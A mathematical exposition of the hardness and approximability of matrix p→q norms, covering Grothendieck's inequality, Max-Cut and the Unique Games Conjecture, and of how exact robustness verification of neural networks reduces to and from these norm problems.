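The conjecture still lacks a general proof for the cases in the last row. Anderson, Bakshi and Hopkins (2026), in *Entrywise Low-Rank Approximation and Matrix p→q Norms via Global Correlation Rounding*, describe the 2→q norms with q > 2 as NP-hard and credit Barak and colleagues, although the theorem in Barak's paper concerns q = 4. Anderson and colleagues call the case p < 2 underexplored. No algorithm has contradicted the conjecture either. The March 2025 version of Kulmburg's *The Generalized Matrix Norm Problem* (2023) still lists only the three easy families as exactly solvable.

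Even for p = 2, much less is known about approximating the norm than about computing it exactly. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, point out that there might still be a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the 2→4 norm of a matrix with d columns within a factor of d^ε, for any fixed ε > 0.

The closest new hardness result comes from *Inapproximability of ℓ1→ℓ2 Subspace Distortion* (Bhattiprolu, November 2026), which studies the largest ratio ‖x‖_2/‖x‖_1 among the vectors of a given subspace. Over the whole space, this maximum is the 1→2 norm of the identity matrix, which is 1. When x is restricted to a subspace, the maximum is hard to approximate even within factors that grow almost as fast as a power of the dimension, assuming that randomized algorithms cannot solve all of NP in quasipolynomial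 time (slightly more than polynomial). The restriction can make an easy norm hard because a slice of the ℓ1 ball can have far more corners than the 2n corners of the full ball.

This does not yet settle whether the ordinary p→2 norms with 1 < p < 2, where x ranges over the whole l_p ball, are hard to approximate. These norms are the duals of the 2→q norms with q > 2. Bhattiprolu expects that a hardness proof will take further ideas, even if the subspace result extends to all p < 2.

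### Matrices without negative entries

For p ≥ q, the hardness comes from the signs of the entries. If A has no negative entries, replacing every x_i by |x_i| never makes ‖Ax‖_q smaller, so only nonnegative vectors matter. When p = ∞, the best x has every coordinate equal to 1. The ∞→q norm is then the l_q norm of the vector of row sums, which for q = 1 is the sum of the entries. Dropping the minus sign from the example matrix gives a matrix N with rows (1, 2) and (3, 2), whose ∞→1 norm is 8 because x = (1, 1) now maximizes the absolute values of both entries of Nx.

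For finite p, the right balance between coordinates is less obvious, but a change of variables helps. As Objois and Vladu explain, Steinberg replaced each x_i with u_i = x_i^p, which turns the condition ‖x‖_p = 1 into the requirement that the u_i sum to 1. If p ≥ q, ‖Ax‖_q is a concave function of u, so standard convex optimization methods can find its maximum.

A simpler method, which Boyd proposed in 1974, generalizes the power iteration that computes the largest singular value. It starts from a positive vector x and repeats these steps for p > 1:

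1. Compute Ax and raise each entry to the power q − 1.
2. Multiply the result by Aᵀ and raise each entry to the power 1/(p − 1).
3. Rescale the result to l_p length 1 and use it as the new x.

For p = q = 2, this is repeated multiplication by AᵀA. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan proved that for p ≥ q the method gets within any chosen relative error in polynomial time, after a tiny adjustment that makes the zero entries positive. If all the entries are positive, there is only one best nonnegative x of length 1, so the method cannot converge to the wrong one.

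Each step also gives a lower and an upper bound on the norm, based on the coordinates that grew least and most. For the 3→3 norm of N, starting from (1, 1), the first step puts the norm between 4.08 and 4.38. The second narrows this to between 4.241 and 4.253, and the third gives 4.248 to three decimals. Computing the same norm is NP-hard for matrices with entries of both signs. Objois and Vladu later found a faster algorithm for nonnegative matrices, whose running time at a fixed accuracy is nearly proportional to the number of nonzero entries.

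Nonnegative entries do not help in the same way when p < q. For the 2→4 norm of the 2×2 identity matrix, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the maximum of 1, while the unit vector halfway between them gives only 0.84. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan note that in larger matrices the best x tends to concentrate on a dense block of entries, which makes the problem resemble finding the densest part of a graph. Apart from the easy families, Objois and Vladu know of no polynomial-time algorithm for p < q, even for nonnegative matrices.

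## How closely can the hard norms be approximated?

A polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the ∞→1 norm of any matrix to within a factor of 1.78. It relaxes the problem to an easy one by replacing the signs with unit vectors, then turns the vectors back into signs. Results from autumn 2026 imply that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor than this relaxation does, unless P = NP. For some other norms, such as 4→4, a polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed even a factor of 1,000 would imply P = NP.

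### From signs to vectors

The relaxation starts from the bilinear form of the norm, the maximum of Σ a_ij y_i x_j over all choices of signs, and has three steps:

1. Replace each column sign x_j with a unit vector u_j, each row sign y_i with a unit vector v_i, and each product y_i x_j with the inner product v_i·u_j.
2. Find the unit vectors that maximize Σ a_ij v_i·u_j.
3. Round each vector to 1 or −1.

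In one dimension the only unit vectors are 1 and −1, so every choice of signs is still available after step 1. The maximum therefore cannot decrease, and the relaxed value is an upper bound on the norm.

Step 2 is easy because the total depends only on the inner products between the vectors. These form a symmetric matrix G that is positive semidefinite and has 1s on its diagonal, and every such matrix comes from some set of unit vectors. The average of two such matrices is another one, and the total is linear in the entries of G, so a search can't get stuck at an inferior point as the alternating method did. This is a semidefinite program, and standard solvers find the maximum to any desired precision in polynomial time.

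For the example matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, −2), the best v_i points in the direction of row i's combination of u_1 and u_2. The total is then |u_1 + 2u_2| + |3u_1 − 2u_2|. If c is the cosine of the angle between u_1 and u_2, this equals

√(5 + 4c) + √(13 − 12c)

With signs, c can only be 1, which gives 4, or −1, which gives 6. With vectors, c can be anything from −1 to 1, and the maximum is about 6.11, at c = −2/3. The relaxed value is less than 2% above the true norm of 6.

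The rounding step picks a random direction g and gives each vector the sign of its inner product with g. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees get opposite signs with probability θ/180. In the example, θ is about 132 degrees, so x_1 and x_2 differ in about 73% of attempts. When they do, the best row signs give the true maximum of 6.

### Grothendieck's inequality

Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s, long before anyone solved semidefinite programs, that the relaxed value is never more than a constant times the true norm. The constant is the same for matrices of every size. Its smallest possible value is the Grothendieck constant, K_G. If R is the relaxed value, then

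R / K_G ≤ ‖A‖_{∞→1} ≤ R

Simple rounding does not prove this, because for unit vectors u and v the expected product of the two rounded signs is (2/π) arcsin(u·v), which is not proportional to u·v. When A has entries of both signs, large positive and negative terms can nearly cancel, and small distortions in each term can then add up to more than the remaining sum.

Krivine found a remedy in 1977. Before rounding, he replaced the vectors with new unit vectors whose inner products are sin(c u·v), for a fixed number c. The arcsine then undoes the sine, and the expected total is exactly 2c/π times the relaxed value. The new vectors come from the series

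sin(ct) = ct − (ct)³/6 + (ct)⁵/120 − …

Each power (u·v)^k is the inner product of two vectors, one listing all products of k coordinates of u and the other listing those of v. Krivine stacked these lists with suitable weights and put the minus signs on the row vectors only. The squared length of each stacked vector is c + c³/6 + c⁵/120 + …, which equals 1 when c = ln(1 + √2), about 0.881. Rounding therefore keeps 56% of the relaxed value on average, so K_G is at most π/(2 ln(1 + √2)), about 1.7822.

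The minus signs require separate vectors for rows and columns, so the trick fails if a problem forces x = y and the matrix is not positive semidefinite. Bhattiprolu and colleagues note that the best known approximation guarantee for that problem grows like the logarithm of the matrix size.

Krivine conjectured that 1.7822 was the exact value of K_G. Braverman, Makarychev, Makarychev and Naor disproved this in 2011 without giving a smaller number. The best lower bound was then 1.6769, which Davie and Reeds had found independently. In August 2026, Saha, Li and colleagues raised it to 1.7135 in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, working with an AI research system. Earlier lower bounds came from matrices with a large gap between the relaxed value and the norm. Saha and colleagues instead used Naor and Regev's theorem that generalized versions of Krivine's rounding come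 arbitrarily close to K_G. Any limit that no such rounding can beat is therefore a lower bound on K_G.

*Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant* (Heilman, Jones and Malavolta, 2026) proves that K_G lies between 1.773 and 1.7799, so Krivine's rounding is within about half a percent of the best possible. The paper's numerical experiments suggest that K_G is about 1.779.

### Better factors for special matrices

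For a positive semidefinite matrix M, simple rounding is enough. Here the row and column vectors can be the same, and the series for the arcsine has only positive coefficients:

arcsin t = t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + …

Raising every entry of G to the same whole power gives another positive semidefinite matrix, and the sum of the entrywise products of two positive semidefinite matrices is never negative. The terms after t therefore cannot lower the expected total, so it is at least 2/π times the relaxed value. This is Nesterov's bound, and it puts the relaxed value within a factor of π/2, about 1.571, of the norm.

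Max-Cut allows an even better factor. An edge contributes (1 − x_i x_j)/2 to the size of a cut, which is 1 if the signs x_i and x_j differ and 0 otherwise. In 1995 Goemans and Williamson replaced the signs with unit vectors, solved the resulting semidefinite program and rounded the vectors back to signs using a random Gaussian vector, as *SDP Gaps and UGC-Hardness for Max-Cut-Gain* (2009) describes. If the angle between an edge's two vectors is θ degrees, the edge adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxed value, and rounding cuts it with probability θ/180.

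The ratio of these two numbers is smallest, about 0.878, at about 133.6 degrees, where the edge adds 0.845 and rounding cuts it with probability 0.742. Since no edge counts negatively, the same bound holds for the sum over all edges, and the expected cut is at least 0.878 times the relaxed value. The relaxation therefore gives the norm of a graph's matrix B to within a factor of 1/0.878, or about 1.14.

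In the triangle, the best vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Each edge adds (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, so the relaxed cut is 2.25. No other vectors do better, because

|u_1 + u_2 + u_3|² = 3 + 2(u_1·u_2 + u_1·u_3 + u_2·u_3)

cannot be negative, which means that the three inner products add up to at least −1.5. Doubling 2.25 gives a bound of 4.5 on the norm of B, whose true value is 4. Rounding does not lose anything further here. Any line through the centre that misses all three vectors has one of them on one side and two on the other, which is a maximum cut.

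Applying Grothendieck's relaxation directly to B gives a looser bound. The best row vector for an edge points along u_i − u_j, so the relaxed value is the sum of the distances |u_i − u_j|. When the vectors u_i are 120 degrees apart, each distance is √3 and the total is 3√3, or about 5.20. This is again the maximum, because the squared distances add up to at most 9.

An edge whose vectors are a distance d apart contributes d²/2 to the bound on the norm in Max-Cut's relaxation and d in Grothendieck's. If the vectors are signs (±1), d is either 0 or 2, and the two contributions are equal. For unit vectors with d strictly between 0 and 2, d is larger than d²/2. Grothendieck's relaxation is therefore never the tighter of the two on the matrix B of a graph.

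The Laplacian recovers the better bound for the triangle. Its relaxed value is 9 and its true norm is 8, and halving these gives 4.5 and 4. Two matrices that encode the same cut problem can therefore give different bounds.

### Lower bounds and the Unique Games Conjecture

Håstad's limit of 16/17 for Max-Cut assumes only that P ≠ NP. The proof starts from systems of equations modulo 2 with three variables each, for which Håstad had shown that finding even an approximately best solution is NP-hard. Trevisan, Sorkin, Sudan and Williamson designed small graphs, called gadgets, to replace the equations. A cut can contain more of a gadget's edges if the corresponding assignment satisfies the gadget's equation.

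Since 16/17 is about 0.941, this left a gap between the known algorithm and the known limit. Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell closed it in 2007, but only by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot had proposed in 2002. In August 2026, *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* still listed the gap as open.

A unique game consists of a graph, a set of k colours and a rule for each edge. The rule matches the colours at one end of the edge one-to-one with the colours at the other (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). The aim is to colour the nodes so that as many edges as possible obey their rules. Max-Cut is a unique game with two colours, in which every rule requires the ends to differ.

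The procedure that looks for a cut containing every edge also checks whether a colouring can satisfy all the rules. In a connected graph, one node's colour determines all the others, so there are only k colourings to try. But if even 1% of the rules have to fail, this method may not work, because following an edge whose rule fails can give the wrong colours to the nodes reached after it.

Khot conjectured that this difficulty is extreme. For any small ε and δ, there should be a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of game:

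- games where some colouring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules
- games where no colouring satisfies more than a share δ

To link this to Max-Cut, Khot and colleagues replaced each node of the game with the corners of a k-dimensional cube, one dimension per colour. After relabelling the coordinates according to the rules, they joined corners that differ in about 84% of their coordinates. Splitting the corners by the sign of a single coordinate cuts about 84% of the edges, and the chosen coordinate gives the node's colour. A split that depends only slightly on each coordinate cuts at most about 74%. Vectors at 133.6 degrees give the same two percentages, whose ratio is 0.878. An algorithm that beat this ratio for Max-Cut could detect whether the game has a good colouring.

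The conjecture is now a theorem. OpenAI released a proof by an internal AI model on 6 October 2026. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, reports that the version of the proof written for the proof checker Lean covers the full statement. The proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a unique game in which nearly all constraints can be satisfied together if the formula is satisfiable, and only a small fraction can be otherwise.

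*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) reports that the best previous evidence was a hardness result for games in which a colouring can satisfy half of the rules. To get from half to nearly all, the model devised a new way of encoding answers, together with random noise that rarely changes a correctly encoded answer. Xie notes that the model was working on a different question, about the limits of basic semidefinite relaxations, and reached the conjecture as a subgoal.

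The same release contains a direct proof for Max-Cut that does not use unique games. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reports that, on simple unweighted graphs, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum cut above the Goemans–Williamson constant, about 0.878. This limit therefore requires no assumption beyond P ≠ NP.

Briët, Regev and Saket had already shown that approximating the ∞→1 norm within any factor below π/2 is NP-hard. Raghavendra and Steurer had shown hardness up to the larger factor K_G under the Unique Games Conjecture, so with the conjecture proved, their result also depends only on P ≠ NP. The table gives every limit as a factor of at least 1, so 16/17 becomes 17/16, or about 1.06.

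| Problem | Factor the relaxation guarantees | NP-hard to beat, known before October 2026 | NP-hard to beat now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut, or the norm of B | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| ∞→1 norm, positive semidefinite | 1.571 | 1.571 | 1.571 |
| ∞→1 norm, any matrix | K_G | 1.571 | K_G |

The best approximation factor for general matrices is thus exactly K_G, though nobody has yet proved its fourth digit. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the conjecture as implying that even slightly improving on the semidefinite relaxation is NP-hard for a whole range of other optimization problems.

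These limits concern the worst case over all matrices or graphs. On the triangle, the relaxed value was only 12.5% too high, and rounding found the optimum. *On the Approximability of Max-Cut on 3-Colorable Graphs* (2026) shows that an algorithm can guarantee a ratio above 0.878 when the graph has a large independent set (a group of nodes with no edges between them). Requiring only that the graph be 3-colourable does not improve the guarantee.

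### Why 2 is the dividing line

Grothendieck's inequality also gives a constant factor for every p→q norm with q ≤ 2 ≤ p. By duality, such a norm is the largest value of y·Ax over ‖x‖_p ≤ 1 and ‖y‖_{q*} ≤ 1. We again replace the numbers x_j and y_i with vectors u_j and v_i, but this time their lengths can vary, subject to

Σ |u_j|^p ≤ 1 and Σ |v_i|^{q*} ≤ 1

The squared lengths |u_j|² are diagonal entries of G, so the first condition requires the (p/2)-th powers of these entries to add up to at most 1. This describes a convex set when p ≥ 2 but not, in general, when p < 2. The second condition is convex when q* ≥ 2, that is, when q ≤ 2. An efficient solver can therefore handle both conditions when q ≤ 2 ≤ p.

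The rounding replaces each vector u_j with a number x_j, equal to either |u_j| or −|u_j|, and treats each v_i the same way. This preserves the lengths, so the conditions on them still hold. Applying Grothendieck's inequality to the matrix with entries a_ij |v_i| |u_j| shows that some choice of signs keeps at least 1/K_G of the relaxed value. Bhattiprolu and colleagues trace this guarantee to Nesterov's work.

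Some pairs allow smaller factors, which depend on the normal distribution. Let γ_r be the r-th root of the average of |g|^r, where g is a standard normal random number. For example, γ_1 is about 0.80 and γ_2 is 1. Bhattiprolu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to approximate a p→q norm with q ≤ 2 ≤ p within any factor below 1/(γ_{p*}γ_q). For the 2→1 and ∞→2 norms, this bound is √(π/2), or about 1.25, which Steinberg's algorithm achieves. For the 4→4/3 norm, the bound is about 1.32, but their later algorithm guarantees only about 1.50.

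When p ≥ q and both exponents are on the same side of 2, the proofs that rule out every constant factor outside the easy families use the tensor product A⊗A. This larger matrix contains all products of two entries of A. When p ≤ q, including p = q, the norm of A⊗A is the square of the norm of A. So if it is NP-hard to distinguish norm 1 from norm 1.1, it is also NP-hard to distinguish 1 from 1.21, and further products raise the factor above any constant. Random matrices that nearly preserve lengths extend the result from p→p norms to pairs with p > q.

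This amplification fails for the ∞→1 norm, as it must if the norm can be approximated within a constant factor. Let H have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its norm is 2, but the norm of H⊗H is 8 instead of 2² = 4, reached at x = (1, 1, 1, −1). The relaxed value of H is 2√2, whose square is also 8, so taking the product closes the gap between the norm and its relaxation.

Where amplification works, repeating it more than a fixed number of times gives a stronger limit. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan ruled out factors of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0, which grow faster than any power of log n but slower than any fixed power of n. The proof uses matrices of more than polynomial size, so it needs the stronger assumption that no quasipolynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in NP. The best general guarantee that Bhattiprolu and colleagues cite is again Steinberg's. Its factor for an n×n matrix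 grows like n^(25/128), or about 15 for n = 1,000,000, ignoring a constant factor.

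## Does exact verification contain the norm problem?

Exact verification contains the problem of computing the ∞→1 norm when the perturbation is measured in l_infinity. For any matrix A, there is a network with one hidden layer whose worst-case output is a fixed multiple of the ∞→1 norm of A. A program for exact verification could therefore compute this norm, so exact verification is NP-hard too. This follows directly from the definitions. The best-known hardness proofs for verification start from logical formulas, but one of them relies on the same trick.

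### A network that computes the norm

The construction uses the identity

|z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z)

At most one of the two terms is nonzero, and that term equals |z|. Two ReLU neurons can therefore compute an absolute value. If A has rows r_1, …, r_m, then ‖Ax‖_1 is the sum of the |r_i·x|, so the function

f(x) = ‖Ax‖_1 = Σ [max(0, r_i·x) + max(0, −r_i·x)]

is a one-hidden-layer network with 2m neurons. Its input weights are the entries of A and their negatives, its output weights are all 1, and its biases are all 0. Multiplying x by ε multiplies f(x) by ε, so the maximum of f over ‖x‖_∞ ≤ ε is exactly ε times the ∞→1 norm of A.

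We can centre the network on another input x0 by giving the two neurons for row i the biases −r_i·x0 and r_i·x0. The network then computes ‖A(x − x0)‖_1. A perturbation δ of x0 produces the output ‖Aδ‖_1, so the worst-case output is the same for every x0.

A verifier returns only yes or no, but we can again use binary search to find the norm of an integer matrix. For any integer K, the norm is at least K exactly when some perturbation pushes f above ε(K − 1/2). If the absolute values of the entries add up to a million, we need at most 20 queries.

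To turn f into a classifier, let the rival class have logit f(x) and the correct class a constant logit c. The correct class's margin at x0 is then c. If ties go to the correct class, the classifier is robust exactly when ε times the norm is at most c.

The matrix B of a graph gives especially simple networks. Each hidden neuron computes max(0, x_i − x_j) for two nodes that share an edge, so it reads only two inputs, with weights 1 and −1. The output layer has no negative weights, so the network is convex. Exact verification is NP-hard even for these networks, because finding a network's worst case also finds a maximum cut of the graph.

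### The triangle as a classifier

For the triangle graph, the network has 3 inputs and 6 neurons, and it computes

f(x) = |x_1 − x_2| + |x_1 − x_3| + |x_2 − x_3|

The norm of B is 4, so with x0 = 0 and ε = 0.1 the rival's logit can reach at most 0.4. A classifier with a margin of 0.5 is therefore robust, but one with a margin of 0.35 is not. The perturbation (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) changes the second classifier's prediction. The terms for edges 1–3 and 2–3 become 0.2 each and the term for edge 1–2 stays at zero, so the rival's logit rises to 0.4.

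The signs of this perturbation put node 3 in one group and nodes 1 and 2 in the other, which is a maximum cut of the triangle. Dividing the margin by the norm gives the largest radius at which each classifier is robust, 0.125 for the first and 0.0875 for the second. Finding this radius for an arbitrary graph is as hard as finding the size of its maximum cut.

Ignoring ties, the six neurons produce only six of the 64 conceivable on/off patterns, one for each way of ordering the three inputs by size. When x_1 > x_2 > x_3, for example, f(x) is 2(x_1 − x_3). Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the same kind of neuron, one for each arrow of a directed graph. They prove that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a layer of ReLU neurons always gives different outputs for different inputs.

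The ∞→1 norm also appears in work on Lipschitz constants, which are the largest ratios of output change to input change. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) proves that computing this norm is equivalent to finding the largest l_1 norm of any point in a zonotope, the set of sums of given vectors, each multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. In a one-hidden-layer network, each multiplier corresponds to a neuron's slope, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) uses this correspondence to show that a common estimate of the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute for such networks.

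The zonotope problem is much older than neural network verification. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) credits Bodlaender and colleagues with proving in 1990 that the problem is NP-hard in the l_p norm for every whole number p ≥ 1.

### Proofs that start from 3-SAT

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reached the hardness of ReLU verification by a different route. They reduced from 3-SAT. Each clause of a 3-SAT formula contains three literals, which are variables or their negations, and at least one of them must be true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and combines the inputs using small building blocks called gadgets:

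- **Negation:** 1 − x.
- **Clause:** 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), where a, b and c are the values of the literals. This is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- **Conjunction:** the sum of the clause outputs, which equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true.

This works if every input is 0 or 1. But a verifier also considers all the values in between, and linear constraints on the inputs cannot exclude them without also excluding some of the corners. Katz and colleagues therefore added a gadget for each variable,

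max(0, τ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + τ)

where τ is a very small number. They required its output to lie between 0 and τ, and stated that this forces x to be within τ of 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this gadget's output lies in the permitted range for every x between 0 and 1, which breaks the reduction. At x = 1/2, for example, the output is 0. If every input is 1/2, every literal is also 1/2, including the negated ones. The literals of each clause then add up to 1.5, so every clause gadget outputs 1, and the network accepts the input even if the formula has no satisfying assignment.

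Sälzer and Lange repair this by using |x − 1/2| − 1/2 instead and requiring it to be 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. Two ReLU neurons compute the absolute value, as in the norm network. Katz and colleagues had published a different repair in a 2021 journal version.

Sälzer and Lange then showed that a single hidden layer is enough. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network has 2n + m ReLU neurons and computes

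g(x) = Σ |x_i − 1/2| − Σ max(0, 1 − a_j − b_j − c_j)

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, so the allowed inputs form the l_infinity ball of radius 1/2 around the point (1/2, …, 1/2). The first sum is at most n/2 and equals n/2 only at the corners. At a corner, the second sum is the number of false clauses. The worst case therefore equals n/2 if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

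If no assignment satisfies the formula, and each clause has three different variables, the worst-case value of g is at most n/2 − 1. Rounding any x to the nearest corner gives an assignment that makes some clause false. If the three inputs in that clause move a total distance s during rounding, then at x the first sum is at least s below n/2, and the clause subtracts at least 1 − s. So g(x) is at least 1 below n/2.

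For example, three variables allow eight different clauses if each clause uses all three. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the formula containing all eight has no solution. The network has 3 inputs and 14 neurons, and its worst case is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Deleting any one clause raises the worst case to 1.5.

The sum of absolute values favours all corners equally, and the sum of clause terms determines which one is best. Hendrickx and Olshevsky's proof for p→p norms has the same structure, with a matrix C that favours sign vectors and a graph matrix B that determines which sign vector is best. For the ∞→1 norm, B alone has both effects.

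Sälzer and Lange also proved that verification stays NP-hard if every weight and bias is one of three values: zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number. Their proof uses networks with eight layers and works for any choice of the two nonzero numbers. The graph networks use only the values −1, 0 and 1, so with those values verification is NP-hard even for one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues prove hardness for every input region that contains an open set, not only for boxes.

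### Why "not robust" is in NP

Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is in NP because a successful attack is easy to check by running the network on it and looking at the output. Sälzer and Lange noticed that this argument has a gap because it does not show that the attack has a short description.

They closed the gap by using the neurons' on/off pattern as the certificate, as Wurm also did later for robustness. In the triangle classifier with margin 0.35, one such pattern has the neurons for x_1 − x_2, x_1 − x_3 and x_2 − x_3 on and the other three off. This leaves the linear conditions

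−0.1 ≤ x_3 ≤ x_2 ≤ x_1 ≤ 0.1 and 2(x_1 − x_3) > 0.35

Linear programming finds a solution, such as (0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Sälzer and Lange point out that when a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one that is short to write down. So if any attack succeeds, there is a successful attack with a short description, and that attack can serve as the certificate after all.

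Deciding whether a successful l_infinity perturbation exists is therefore NP-complete for ReLU networks, and deciding whether the network is robust is coNP-complete. Wurm proved the coNP-completeness result through a chain of reductions from 3-SAT, one of which involves deciding whether two networks compute the same function.

Verification also reduces to the norm problem. Max-Cut is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time procedure can turn any question in NP into a question about cuts, and then into one about the ∞→1 norm. One such question is whether an arbitrary ReLU network has a successful perturbation. As yes-or-no problems, exact verification and the norm problem are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

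The reduction in this direction is much less direct. The norm network's worst case equals the norm, up to the factor ε. The general procedure instead starts by encoding the steps of checking a certificate as a logical formula. The procedure preserves the yes-or-no answer but not the size of the worst case, so a good approximation of the norm need not give a good approximation of the network's worst case.

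### Smooth activation functions

The on/off certificate depends on ReLU being piecewise linear. Suppose the neurons apply z² instead. Such a network can multiply two inputs, because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2

It can therefore express systems of polynomial equations, some of which have only irrational solutions. For example, the solutions of x² = 2 are irrational, so an exact certificate can't be written as a fraction.

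Wurm's *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (2023) studies how the activation function affects a more general form of verification, which allows any linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. The problem is NP-complete for every piecewise linear activation with rational coefficients that is not linear. For polynomial activations of degree 2 or more, it is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. This class contains NP, and researchers believe it is larger.

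For some activations, no one knows whether an algorithm exists that always gives the right answer. *Verisig* (2018) showed that one exists for sigmoid networks if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement about exponentials, is true. The sigmoid function is e^z/(1 + e^z), so a verifier can replace each neuron with the equation (e^z + 1)y = e^z. Verification then becomes a question about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide all such questions, and the problem is still open.

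Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved a converse. An algorithm for exact verification would settle Tarski's problem if it could handle networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common function NLReLU(z) = ln(1 + max(0, z)). For x between 0 and 1,

ln x = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)

so these networks can express logarithms. They can then express products, since the logarithm of ab is ln a + ln b. With only one hidden layer, Isac and colleagues note, sigmoid verification is known to be decidable.

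These difficulties come from demanding an exact answer. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a version of the verification problem with a tolerance δ. The program must answer yes if some allowed input gives an output within δ of the target region, and no if every output is more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this version is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and other common smooth activations, even with six neurons per layer.

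| Activation function | Kind of answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| linear | exact | polynomial time |
| ReLU and other piecewise linear functions | exact | NP-complete |
| polynomials of degree 2 or more | exact | ∃ℝ-complete |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU together | exact | decidable only if Tarski's problem is |
| sigmoid, tanh and other common smooth functions | with a tolerance | NP-complete |

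A tolerance therefore guarantees that an algorithm exists, but the problem remains NP-hard. Smoothing does not help either, as the norm network shows. The softplus function ln(1 + e^z) is a smooth version of ReLU. For any k > 0, ln(1 + e^(kz))/k is greater than max(0, z), but by no more than (ln 2)/k. With k = 1,000, replacing all six neurons in the triangle network raises its output by at most 0.0042. The worst case is then between 0.4 and 0.4042, so the classifier with margin 0.5 is still robust and the one with margin 0.35 still isn't.

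### Constructed and trained networks

All these hardness proofs construct networks whose weights encode a chosen graph or formula, so they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. For one fixed network, input and radius, the correct answer is a single word, and a program that prints that word is fast.

Even the constructed families contain easy cases. The triangle network computes twice the difference between its largest and smallest inputs, so its worst case is obvious. A graph network is also easy to verify whenever some cut contains every edge of its graph.

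Sälzer and Lange show that restricting a network's depth or its set of permitted weights is not enough to make verification easy. They argue that practical networks easily meet the structural requirements for hardness, so useful classes of easy networks are unlikely to exist. But a trained network can use the same weights as a hard one without arranging them to encode a difficult formula.

The norm network is also unusual in that x0 lies exactly at the switching point of every neuron. However small ε is, a perturbation can turn any neuron on. Shrinking ε reduces the worst case proportionally but does not make the signs any easier to choose.

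At a typical input of a trained network, no neuron is exactly at its switching point. If ε is small enough, none of them switches, so the network is linear on the whole ball and the dual norm gives the worst case. This can happen in the triangle network too. Suppose we keep its biases at zero but perturb the input (1, 0.5, 0) instead, again with ε = 0.1. The differences between the coordinates are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and a perturbation can change each by at most 0.2, so none changes sign. The network then equals 2(x_1 − x_3) throughout the ball, and its worst case is 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4.

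Larger values of ε allow more neurons to switch, and how many switch depends on the network and the input. Bournez and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. The solver had to consider both states for only a fraction of the neurons, but it still ran out of time on some properties.

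## Does the hardness depend on the norm that measures the perturbation?

The hardness depends on the norm for convex networks but not for networks in general. For a convex network, exact verification is easy if the perturbations are bounded in the l_1 norm and NP-hard if they are bounded in the l_2 or l_infinity norm, as with the corresponding matrix norms. For networks with output weights of both signs, exact verification is NP-hard in every l_p norm and at every radius.

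### Convex networks

The norm network f(x) = ‖Ax‖_1 sums absolute values in its last layer, so its output norm is always l_1. If perturbations of x0 = 0 have l_p norm at most ε, the largest output is ε‖A‖_{p→1}. Changing the norm that measures the perturbation therefore changes only p, and the p→1 norm is easy to compute only when p = 1.

The easy case extends to convex networks of any depth. The maximum of a convex network with d inputs over the l_1 ball again lies at one of the ball's 2d corners, so a verifier needs to run the network only 2d times, or 1,568 times for a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels. In the triangle network, all six corners give 2ε.

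The reduction from Max-Cut covers l_infinity. For l_2, we can build a hard network from the transpose of a graph's matrix B. By duality, the 2→1 norm of Bᵀ equals the ∞→2 norm of B, which is 2√c if the graph's maximum cut is c. The network ‖Bᵀx‖_1 has one input per edge and two neurons per node. For the triangle it computes

f(x) = |x_12 + x_13| + |x_23 − x_12| + |x_13 + x_23|

An l_2 perturbation of length ε can raise this from 0 to 2√2ε, or about 2.83ε, by adding ε/√2 to both x_13 and x_23. Edges 1–3 and 2–3 form a maximum cut of the triangle. In any graph, one of the worst l_2 perturbations changes the inputs for the edges of a maximum cut by equal amounts, up to sign, and leaves the other inputs unchanged. Finding the worst case is therefore as hard as finding the size of the maximum cut.

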